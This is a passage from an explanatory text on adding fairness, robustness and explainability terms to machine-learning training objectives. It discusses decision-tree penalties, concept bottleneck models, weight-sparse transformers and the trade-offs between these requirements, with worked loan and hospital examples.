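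### Protection covers only the changes used in training

The robust objective takes the maximum loss over only the changes that the engineer has permitted, so training does not optimise the model to withstand any others. To see how specific the protection can be, suppose one linear model puts a weight of 1 on a single input value and 0 on the rest, while another puts a weight of 0.018 on each of the 3,072 values. The table shows how far different changes can lower each model's margin.

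| Permitted change | Concentrated model | Spread-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by up to 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| One value by up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.018 |

Of two equally accurate models, training against small changes to every input value favours the one that relies mostly on a few of them. But that model is easier to defeat with a large change to a single value, as a sticker on a road sign might make. A model that relies more evenly on many values would be less robust to the small changes and more robust to the large one.

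Many harmless alterations also fall outside the usual limit. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255, although the picture looks the same to a person. Natural distribution shift, such as a new type of camera, is also outside the limit. RobustBench started with limits on each value and on the total change because researchers had studied these most. Its organisers planned to add other kinds of change, and later included common corruptions of images. An engineer can put several kinds of change into the objective, but must describe each one in advance and search for it throughout training. Adding to the set of permitted changes can also raise the largest loss, but cannot lower it.

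Even within one kind of change to the input, the search used in training must be strong enough. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also reports training text classifiers against a weaker attack based on random tokens. No resulting model of any size met the target against the stronger attack.

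## Can explainability be written as a term?

A computer can calculate a fairness term once someone chooses which rates to compare, and a robustness term once someone chooses which changes to permit. Explainability is harder to calculate because it depends on what a person understands when looking at a model. Every explainability term therefore uses a stand-in, such as the number of questions in a decision tree, and relies on the assumption that people understand the model better when the stand-in improves.

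Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add penalties and constraints to the average loss, but leave the choice of penalty to the field of application. For tables of meaningful features, such as age and income, the penalty is usually on the model's size. A size penalty would make little sense for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. They doubt that interpretability has a single best definition, and recommend using whatever measure helps with the problem at hand. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe simplicity as a practical proxy for transparency.

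### One word for several aims

Lipton doubts that interpretability is a single property, partly because people want it for different reasons. They may want to trust a model, learn about causes, judge whether the model will work in new conditions, get information for their own decisions, or check that it treats people fairly. He also distinguishes several properties that might serve these aims. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each of its parts has its own meaning. Other models are opaque, but people can produce explanations of their predictions afterwards.

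A model can have one of these properties without another. A loan officer can step through a five-leaf tree even if its features are called "variable 17" and "variable 42", but she can't say what its splits mean. In a weighted sum of 500 named features, each weight has a clear meaning, but nobody can do the sum in their head. A refused applicant may need neither property if she only wants to know what she could change to get the loan.

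Explainability has several conflicting definitions, which is a strong objection to a universal explainability score but a weaker one to a term with a narrower, stated purpose. Fairness has several conflicting definitions too, and engineers still write terms for each of them. However, an engineer can check a gap in approval rates by counting, whereas she can check simulatability only by asking people to simulate the model.

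### Counting the leaves of a tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a *leaf*, which gives the prediction. The simplest explainability term charges a fixed price for each leaf:

minimise error rate + λ × number of leaves.

Suppose the bank can choose between a tree with 12 leaves and an error rate of 10%, and one with 5 leaves and an error rate of 11%. Their scores are

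- larger tree: 0.10 + 12λ
- smaller tree: 0.11 + 5λ

The scores are equal when 7λ = 0.01, so λ is about 0.0014. Below that value, training selects the larger tree, and above it, the smaller one. With 10,000 past borrowers, a λ of 0.0014 means that an extra leaf must remove at least 14 errors to be worth adding. If the bank only wanted a tree that fits on one page, it could set a maximum number of leaves instead.

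Gradient descent can't minimise a count of leaves, and the number of possible trees is enormous. CART, the usual method since the 1980s, builds a tree from the top down, choosing the split that looks best at each point, and then prunes it. It never goes back to correct a bad split. Newer algorithms find the tree with the lowest possible score by ruling out large groups of trees at once. For example, if a leaf misclassifies only ten of the 10,000 borrowers, splitting it can't remove 14 errors, so the algorithm can ignore every tree that does so.

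Rudin and colleagues compare CART with an optimal method, GOSDT, on a classic small data set called Monk 2. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of test cases correctly, while GOSDT produced one with 9 leaves that classified 73.2% correctly. Here the smaller tree was also more accurate, so an engineer who had tried only CART would have overestimated how much accuracy a simpler tree would lose. This is only an illustration, but Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees improved accuracy on new data by a few percentage points.

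The drawback is computing time, which often grows exponentially with the number of features. In 2021 the best methods could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Vidal and Ferry describe a later method, SPLIT, that optimises the upper levels of the tree exactly and finishes the lower ones greedily. It is much faster and gives nearly optimal trees.

The same kind of term works for *scoring systems*, which add up a few points for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. The SLIM method minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each feature used, and allows only whole numbers of points from a fixed list, so a person can calculate a score on paper.

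Psychology gives some support to counting leaves. Rudin and colleagues cite George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, which favours 5 leaves over 12. But they warn that a sparser model is not always easier to understand, because people resist explanations of complex matters that seem too simple. For loans, they suggest it might work better to combine several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for past defaults, into a larger one. A penalty on total size would discourage this.

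### Making a network easy to imitate

A single tree may be too crude for data such as hourly measurements from a hospital ward. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, keep the neural network but penalise it when only a large tree could imitate it. They calculate the penalty in three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, then prune it.
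3. Count the questions that the tree asks about each example, and take the average.

They prefer this *average path length* to the size of the tree because a good tree may handle most cases quickly and need many steps for a few. The two measures can rank trees differently. In a balanced tree with 8 leaves, every applicant answers three questions. In a lopsided tree with 12 leaves, 90% of applicants might answer one question and the rest six on average, for an overall average of 1.5. The lopsided tree is simpler by path length but more complex by leaf count, and neither measure shows which tree a loan officer would understand better.

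Like the 0/1 loss, path length has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate path length from the first network's weights. It learns from 50 to 100 examples of weights and their true path lengths, which are refreshed as training proceeds. On a speech task, this added about 4% to the training time when they updated the second network every 25 passes through the data.

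The team tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV, and on speech recordings. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the sepsis task, at average path lengths of 2 to 10 questions through the tree, the new penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than ordinary weight penalties did. For one HIV outcome, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. Decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than the penalised networks.

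A sepsis specialist read two of the trees. He found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital puzzled him, because it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others who had it. His puzzlement led to hypotheses about causes missing from the data, the kind of discovery we would expect from the incompleteness argument for explanations.

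However, the doctor reads the tree while the network makes the prediction. Across the tasks, the two agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital. Rudin and colleagues object to all explanations of this type. If the imitation is sometimes wrong, a user who sees a strange rule can't tell whether the fault lies in the network or in the imitation. If it were never wrong, the hospital could discard the network and use the tree. The penalty reduces the problem by training the network to be easier to imitate, but disagreement on nearly one example in five is still a lot for a decision about intensive care.

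In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) address networks that a single tree imitates badly. They define separate contexts that people recognise, then encourage the network to resemble a small tree in each. A bank might use one tree for first-time borrowers and another for existing customers.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

An expert may care less about a model's size than about what it relies on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let her mark features that should not affect a prediction, and add a penalty when they do. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if she has marked feature j as irrelevant to example i, and 0 otherwise. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the possible classes. The objective is

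sum of losses + λ₁ × Σ Aᵢⱼ × (∂Sᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ)² + λ₂‖w‖².

The derivative ∂Sᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ measures how fast the model's output changes when feature j changes slightly. For a logistic regression that puts a weight of w on the marked feature and gives an applicant a probability p of repaying, the derivative equals w(1 − 2p). At p = 0.9, the squared derivative is 2.56 when w = 2 and 0.64 when w = 1, so the penalty pushes the weight towards zero. Applicants with p = 0.5 add nothing to the penalty, because their derivative is zero whatever the weight.

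In one experiment, the researchers added a small grey patch to a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of training images correctly, but only 55% of test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same as on digits without patches. They also added four measurements of flowers to data about breast cancer. Removing these from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

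The engineer can't choose λ₁ by validation accuracy, because the validation images contain the same misleading patches. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the loss. A value ten times too high or too low made little difference in their test, but at much higher values the network did no better than guessing. They also found that experts may not have to mark many examples. On a set of tiny coloured images, marking 50 (0.2%) was enough to change the rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included some of them.

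These experiments show that the penalty works when somebody already knows what is misleading. The researchers had planted the patches themselves and could have erased them from the images, though Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to deletion because experts' marks can be imprecise. The method is also hard to use when people can't interpret individual features, as with most pixels. A doctor who found that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective could use the penalty to make the model ignore asthma. The model would still be wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

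When nobody knows which features to mark, the researchers train a model, mark the features it relied on most, train another model with those features penalised, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the models. On the digits with patches, the second model already recovered the lost accuracy, though the last model sometimes used the patches again.

The penalty term uses an explanation to improve the model's behaviour, which helps under new conditions. It doesn't make the network simpler or its calculation easier for a person to follow (simulatability).

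### Predicting through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build the explanation into the model's structure. One part of the model, g, takes an X-ray and predicts concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. A second part, f, uses only those concepts to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor can read the concepts, correct one that is wrong and see how the prediction changes. Developers need concept labels for the training images but not for new ones.

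The two parts can learn in different ways:

- In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from the concepts that g predicts.
- In *joint* training, both parts minimise the label loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses.

At λ = 0, joint training is the same as ordinary training, and at very large values of λ it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The knee error below is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

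| Training | Knee grade error | Birds misclassified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, even the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The last figure in the table comes from trying to recover the attributes from the ordinary network after training. This produced almost three times as many errors as training with concepts, which is evidence for including them in training.

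Replacing two predicted concepts per X-ray with the recorded values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The recorded labels were a substitute for a doctor's corrections, so the experiment does not include the time a doctor would need or the mistakes she might make. The bird experiment also assumed that all members of a species share the same attributes, and the paper describes those results as optimistic.

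The joint objective creates a risk known as *concept leakage*. The numbers the bottleneck passes on can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the model needs to tell them apart. It could give "black wings" a probability of 99% for one species and 90% for the other. Both count as correct, so concept accuracy stays perfect. The lower probability raises the concept loss by about 0.095, which adds less than 0.001 to the joint objective at the λ of 0.01 used for birds. If the model had no other way to separate the species, its label loss without this signal would be about 0.69, so the signal can lower the objective by far more than it adds. A person who reads "black wings: yes" in both cases would not notice the difference.

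If she corrects the value to "certain", she erases the signal and may make the prediction worse. Something similar may explain one of Koh and colleagues' results. When they trained the joint model on X-rays with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, it predicted the concepts less accurately, and replacing its predictions with the true values slightly increased the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise. It reduces leakage because the part that predicts concepts is then not trained to help predict the label. In the bird experiment, sequential training would have raised the error rate from 19.9% to 24.3%.

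### Language models with few connections

No expert could list all the concepts that a language model uses. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore limit the number of connections and let the model learn the concepts during training. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. In the terms used earlier, this is a constraint on size that the model meets by construction.

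To test whether the models became easier to understand, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on code.

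The team then chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each working out by hand how it operates. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer detects a quotation mark and its kind, and a later layer copies the kind to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to make errors. The researchers tested this, and the whole model failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability did too. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the prediction could have been false.

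Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. When total size was fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making models larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and predictions, but the team found it hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope to build a series that reaches the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. In preliminary work, they also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the first changes the behaviour of the second.

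Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Even in their models, a concept often spreads over several parts that also do other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead tests whether single weights have an explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, far more than in ordinary models.

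### Does explainability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They start from the Rashomon set, the models whose loss is close to the lowest attainable. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the bank's set includes both the tree with 12 leaves and the one with 5. If simple models are scattered throughout the model class, a large Rashomon set is likely to contain at least one of them. A penalty on size then mostly affects the choice among models that are about equally accurate, so it reduces accuracy only slightly.

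They support this with tables of meaningful features, where logistic regression is often hard to beat. The reoffending score in the ProPublica dispute can require more than 130 inputs but seems no more accurate than a very small tree that uses a couple of them. They add that people who can read a model find errors in its data, so interpretability tends to raise accuracy over a whole project, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed data set leave out.

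Vidal and Ferry accept that many models can perform almost equally well, but report that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where combinations of many trees are still the most accurate. Rudin and colleagues also extend their claim to images, and cite the concept bottleneck work among the methods that lose no accuracy. That method lost none on X-rays but did lose some accuracy on birds. The sparse language models, published later, are a much clearer exception to the claim.

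Part of the dispute is over definitions. Rudin and colleagues agree that very small models usually lose accuracy, and claim only that interpretability in general need not reduce it. Since they let each field define interpretability, an engineer can always respond to a loss of accuracy by choosing a less demanding definition. Their claim is most useful as advice to search for a simple model before assuming that a complicated one is necessary. For a lender with a table of incomes and debts, the search takes little effort and often succeeds.

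A large Rashomon set has drawbacks as well. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on how much a single tree can reveal about its training data, and this limit is proportional to the tree's number of leaves. But a small model is easy to attack, because its decision may depend on only a few features. If an attacker learns to fool one model, the bank can switch to another from the Rashomon set that relies on different features. However, each extra model the bank discloses gives outsiders more information about past borrowers. In tests on records of criminal defendants, more varied collections of trees resisted attacks better but also let an attacker reconstruct the training data more accurately.

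### Do better scores help people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations. Experts can use them in their real work, ordinary people can use them in simplified tasks, or researchers can calculate a stand-in with no people involved. Anything inside a training objective belongs to the last kind, so somebody has to establish separately that it predicts the results of the other two. The studies of the terms described above provide little evidence of this:

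| Study | Quantity that training controls | Check involving people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Length of an imitation tree | Comments from clinicians |
| Ross and colleagues | Reliance on marked features | None |
| Koh and colleagues | Errors in concepts | Corrections simulated from recorded labels |
| Gao and colleagues | Number of nonzero weights | Researchers' own reading of three circuits |

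None of them compared people who had the improved model with people who had an ordinary one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, consider this a common failing in the field. They argue that researchers rely too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too rarely run controlled experiments with people.

Their main example is the *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the parts of an input to which a prediction is most sensitive. Most of these maps use gradients, much like those that Ross and colleagues penalise. In a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, seeing such maps for a system that answers questions about images did not make people better at predicting what it would do. Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement in 2020. Adebayo and colleagues had found a possible reason in 2018. When they replaced networks'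 trained weights with random ones, many types of map hardly changed. The maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which people notice anyway.

These experiments show that an explanation can look reasonable to experts even when they learn almost nothing about the model from it. A doctor's approval of a tree is therefore weak evidence that she can predict the network or make better decisions with it. The experiments tested explanations of ordinary networks, so they do not show that a penalty on tree size or a concept bottleneck would also fail.

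Rudin and colleagues suggest involving people even without a perfect measure of explainability. They generate many simple models, let domain experts choose between them, and use the experts' reasons to refine the penalty for the next round. This keeps the final judgement outside the objective, although the method records what experts prefer, not how well they decide.

The bank could test its choice by giving each tree to a different group of loan officers and letting them overrule it. The tree with 5 leaves makes 100 more errors per 10,000 applicants than the tree with 12, so it would be worth its lower accuracy only if it helped officers correct at least 100 more errors per 10,000 applicants, after subtracting any correct decisions they reversed.

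## Do fairness, robustness and explainability terms work against each other?

Besides reducing accuracy, a term for one requirement can make another harder or easier to meet. Experiments have found both effects. Which one occurs depends on the data, how the engineer writes the terms, and how much the original model could be improved.

### The frontier with three measures

The Pareto frontier is easiest to see with a short list of models. Suppose the bank can choose between four, and measures three things for each:

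| | Average error | Gap between groups | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 5% | 12 points | 30% |
| Model Q | 6% | 4 points | 34% |
| Model R | 7% | 9 points | 18% |
| Model S | 8% | 10 points | 25% |

Model S is not on the frontier because model R is better on every measure, so a bank that uses S can switch to R without giving anything up. A bank that uses P can narrow the gap by switching to Q or R, but must give something up either way. Q makes more errors under attack than P, while R makes fewer but loses more ordinary accuracy than Q does. Researchers who compared P with Q would conclude that fairness harms robustness, and those who compared P with R would conclude the opposite.

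Adding a measure can also bring models onto the frontier. Q beats R on both average error and the gap, so R is worth considering only because the bank also cares about attacks.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews every pair among fairness, robustness, explainability, privacy and uncertainty measurement, and finds examples of conflict in each. He deliberately leaves out cases where one requirement helps another, so his review shows that conflicts are common, but not how often they outweigh the benefits.

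### Adversarial training and the harder classes

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, and counted the errors in each class. Every class has the same number of images, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences in errors between classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
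| Ordinary error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Error under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training raised the ordinary error rate by 23.5 percentage points for cats and only 4.3 for cars. Both rates roughly tripled, so the gap between the classes widened in percentage points but stayed about the same as a ratio. Adversarial training also protected cats much less by either measure, cutting their error under attack by 17 points, compared with 66 for cars.

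Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with a different network, data set and defence method. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports that adversarial training seems to widen gaps between classes, and attributes the gaps partly to classes that share features with others. Both studies compare kinds of object, so they are only indirect evidence about groups of people.

### Why fairness and robustness can pull apart

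Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, explain the conflict with two overlapping bell curves, much as Xu and colleagues do. Suppose the bank gives every applicant a score and approves those above a cut-off. Defaulters' scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Repayers' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The two groups are equally large, and an attacker can shift any score by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The best cut-off depends on the aim:

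| Aim | Cut-off | Error, defaulters | Error, repayers | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Equal error rates | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

To equalise the error rates, the bank must move the cut-off towards the defaulters' scores. These are tightly packed, so an attack that shifts scores slightly can then push many defaulters across the cut-off. To resist attacks, the bank must move the cut-off away from the defaulters' scores, which raises the gap between the error rates from 7 points to 12. Tran and colleagues prove that the loss-minimising cut-off lies between the fair and robust ones for a range of spreads and attack sizes. If both groups had the same spread, all three cut-offs would be at zero and the conflict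 would disappear.

The team then trained image networks with a penalty on the difference between each group's loss and the average loss. They used photographs of faces, sorted by ethnicity or age, and two standard collections of object images. As the penalty grew, the gaps in accuracy narrowed, but ordinary errors increased and images moved closer to the decision boundary. In a network that classified faces by ethnicity, the penalty raised errors that appeared only under attack by up to 9%.

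Tran and colleagues also combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training. Training against larger changes to the images made the network more robust at every fairness weight they tried, but greatly increased its errors on unaltered images. Raising the fairness weight moved images back towards the decision boundary.

A partial remedy is to cap the loss of any single example at 1. Under the logarithmic loss, an example with a margin of −5 has a loss of 5.0 and one with a margin of −1 has a loss of 1.3, so a few badly misclassified examples can shift the decision boundary a long way. With the cap, both have a loss of 1. Fair classifiers trained this way made fewer errors under attack. However, the capped loss is flat for every misclassified example, so it gives gradient descent no direction for correcting the error.

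Xu and colleagues instead constrain adversarial training so that no class's error exceeds the average by more than a set limit. They check each class on validation images and raise its Lagrange multiplier if it exceeds the limit. They can also train vulnerable classes against larger changes. The table shows results from using both methods with a limit of 5 points. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

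| | Average error | Worst class | Average error under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with limits | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 9.4% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| SVHN, with limits | 7.7% | 12.8% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

On SVHN every measure improved, so the original network was not on the frontier. On CIFAR-10 average ordinary accuracy fell slightly and the other three measures improved. But the limit did not hold on test images, where the error for the worst CIFAR-10 class was still 9.8 points above the average. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that giving more weight to the weaker classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

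### Explanations that suit some groups better than others

A model can make the same decision about two people for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved. Suppose the model gives one of them 5 points for income and takes off 1 for debt, and gives the other 4 points for income and takes off 3 for debt. Their totals, 4 and 1, are both above the approval threshold of zero, so comparing approval rates shows no difference. But the second applicant is much closer to refusal, and further borrowing would probably harm her chances more.

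Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on four data sets and then trained simple models to imitate them. The table shows how far the simple models' agreement with the network fell below the average in the group with the worst explanations. The LIME method fits a separate simple model around each person.

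| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Two sexes | 6.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

A high average agreement can therefore hide poor explanations for one group, just as a low average loss can hide errors on that group. With LIME, using fewer features was associated with larger gaps between groups, so a term that rewards short explanations may make their quality less equal.

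Training the network itself for demographic parity gave mixed results. For the bar exam, the average difference between groups in how often a decision tree agreed with the network fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the difference in how well the tree reproduced the network's ranking of students rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Bringing the network close to full parity also made it predict that more than 99% of students would pass, which makes it easy to imitate but means people learn very little from the explanation.

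### Terms that help each other

Some terms serve two requirements at once. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalise a network's sensitivity to its inputs:

minimise the average of [ loss + λ × Σⱼ (∂loss/∂xⱼ)² ].

An attacker uses the derivatives to find which pixels to change, and saliency maps often show the same derivatives. Smaller derivatives limit the damage that a small change can do, as smaller weights do in a linear model, and may also remove noise from the maps.

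The researchers tested small networks on images of digits and letters. The penalised networks were robust to altered images designed to fool other networks, and when the changes were large, they were often more robust than adversarially trained networks. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them. On images of house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against direct attacks.

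To study readability, the researchers asked 11 people to judge altered images that had fooled the networks. For handwritten digits, people found the penalised network's mistakes reasonable 42% of the time, compared with 26% for an ordinary network. For house numbers, the figures were 82% and 63%. In such a small study, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Only the researchers' own inspection of the maps supports the claim that the penalty makes explanations easier to read.

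*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training a network to have better "reasons" for its predictions. This training improved robustness and interpretability without reducing accuracy, even though it did not use attacks. Another version of the loss made the explanations even more faithful but did not improve robustness, so the benefit depends on how the engineer defines a good explanation.

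Fairness and robustness can also coincide. Minimising the worst group's loss serves both, and Cruz and Hardt noted that fairness constraints sometimes help under distribution shift or noisy labels.

Suppose 500 applicants in each of two groups have strong applications, and 90% of them would repay. Earlier lenders wrongly recorded half of these repayments in group B as defaults, so only 45% of its strong applicants appear to repay. A model trained on these records approves the strong applicants in group A but refuses those in group B. If all other applicants are unlikely to repay, the way to equalise approval rates that adds the fewest recorded errors is to approve the strong applicants in group B. This adds 50 errors according to the records but removes 400 real ones. On a test set with the same faulty labels, fairness would wrongly appear to have reduced accuracy.

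### Conflicts as demands for stability

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, trace these conflicts to a common source. In their account, each requirement means that a model's behaviour should stay stable under a particular change:

- For fairness, the change is to a protected attribute, such as age.
- For robustness, it is a move to a new environment, such as another hospital.
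- For privacy, it is the addition or removal of one person's training record.
- For explainability, it is a change to something irrelevant, while relevant changes should alter the prediction in ways people can follow.

Imposing one kind of stability everywhere also suppresses information needed for accuracy or another requirement. Binkyte and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, to block only the objectionable influences.

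They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age group affects readmission through laboratory results, which they consider legitimate. It also affects readmission directly and through insurance type, and they consider both of these effects unfair. Hospital policies also affect readmission, but each hospital's records contain artefacts that have no effect.

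In the equations behind the simulation, age group contributes 1.2 to the readmission score through laboratory results (0.8 × 1.5) and 0.2 directly, while one type of insurance adds 1.5. Demographic parity makes no distinction between these routes. The team compared five methods:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory results, insurance and artefacts |
| Privacy | Adds random noise to all four |
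| Fairness | Removes age and penalises the gap in predictions between age groups |
| Partial causal knowledge | Trains with group DRO on six hospitals, and varies patients' insurance as if they belonged to the other age group |
| Full causal graph | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital's identity |

The fairness penalty nearly eliminated the model's reliance on insurance, but it also weakened the useful signal from laboratory results. The model became less accurate and relied more on the artefacts. Noise also reduced accuracy and did not stop an attacker from inferring patients' insurance, but it made the model fairer by reducing its reliance on insurance. The model built from the full graph scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The model built from partial causal knowledge made the best predictions for a hospital whose patients it had not seen in training.

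The comparison's design favours the causal methods. The explainability score is the share of variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital, so a model that uses only those inputs automatically scores 100%. That model was also the only one given the hospital's identity directly, which probably explains its lead in accuracy, since removing informative features can't raise the best attainable accuracy. The method with partial knowledge also trained on four additional simulated hospitals. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge these differences and call the simulation a proof of concept, with a single set of coefficients. It shows how a selective constraint can avoid a conflict, but not how often it would in practice.

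### The causal structure is seldom known

In the simulation, the researchers knew the causal graph because they had written it. A real hospital would have to rely on experts, who may disagree, or infer the graph from data under strong assumptions. Binkyte and colleagues accept that a wrong graph can make a model ignore things it should use. Popoola and Sheppard likewise argue that without causal assumptions, nobody can establish from observed data whether a model's explanations are fair.

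Methods that need only part of the graph learn which relations are stable by comparing environments, so they fail if every hospital in the data shares the same misleading pattern. Binkyte and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Rosenfeld and others that invariant risk minimisation can fail when trained on too few environments.

Even a correct graph doesn't determine which influences are unfair. In the simulation, insurance type does affect readmission, but the researchers excluded it on moral grounds. A model that ignores it will underestimate the risk for some patients, who might then miss follow-up care they need. Binkyte and colleagues agree that some conflicts are about values, and that a graph can only make them explicit. Their proposal is most useful where people already agree on what should count and have good evidence about causes.

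### Training with several terms at once

Several methods from 2026 train for fairness and explainability together. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* adds two weighted terms to the usual loss. One penalises departures from equalised odds, and the other penalises explanations that depend on group membership among people with the same actual outcome. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* combines a term that discourages a model from encoding people's demographic group with one that trains it to give the same reasons people give. It weights these terms at 0.5 and 0.2.

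Neither objective includes a term for adversarial robustness, and the joint objectives of Tran, Xu and their colleagues have no term for explainability, so these experiments do not show how fairness, robustness and explainability would interact in a single model.

Joint training also makes the weights harder to choose, because the effect of one depends on the others. Suppose the bank selects among models P, Q and R by minimising

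average error + λ₁ × gap + λ₂ × error under attack.

When the robustness weight λ₂ is 0, the combined objective selects the fairest model, Q, once the fairness weight λ₁ exceeds 0.125. Raising λ₂ to 0.5 raises that threshold to 1.4. An engineer who set the fairness weight first and added the robustness term later could therefore lose much of the fairness she had gained. Testing every combination of five values for each of three weights would take 125 training runs.

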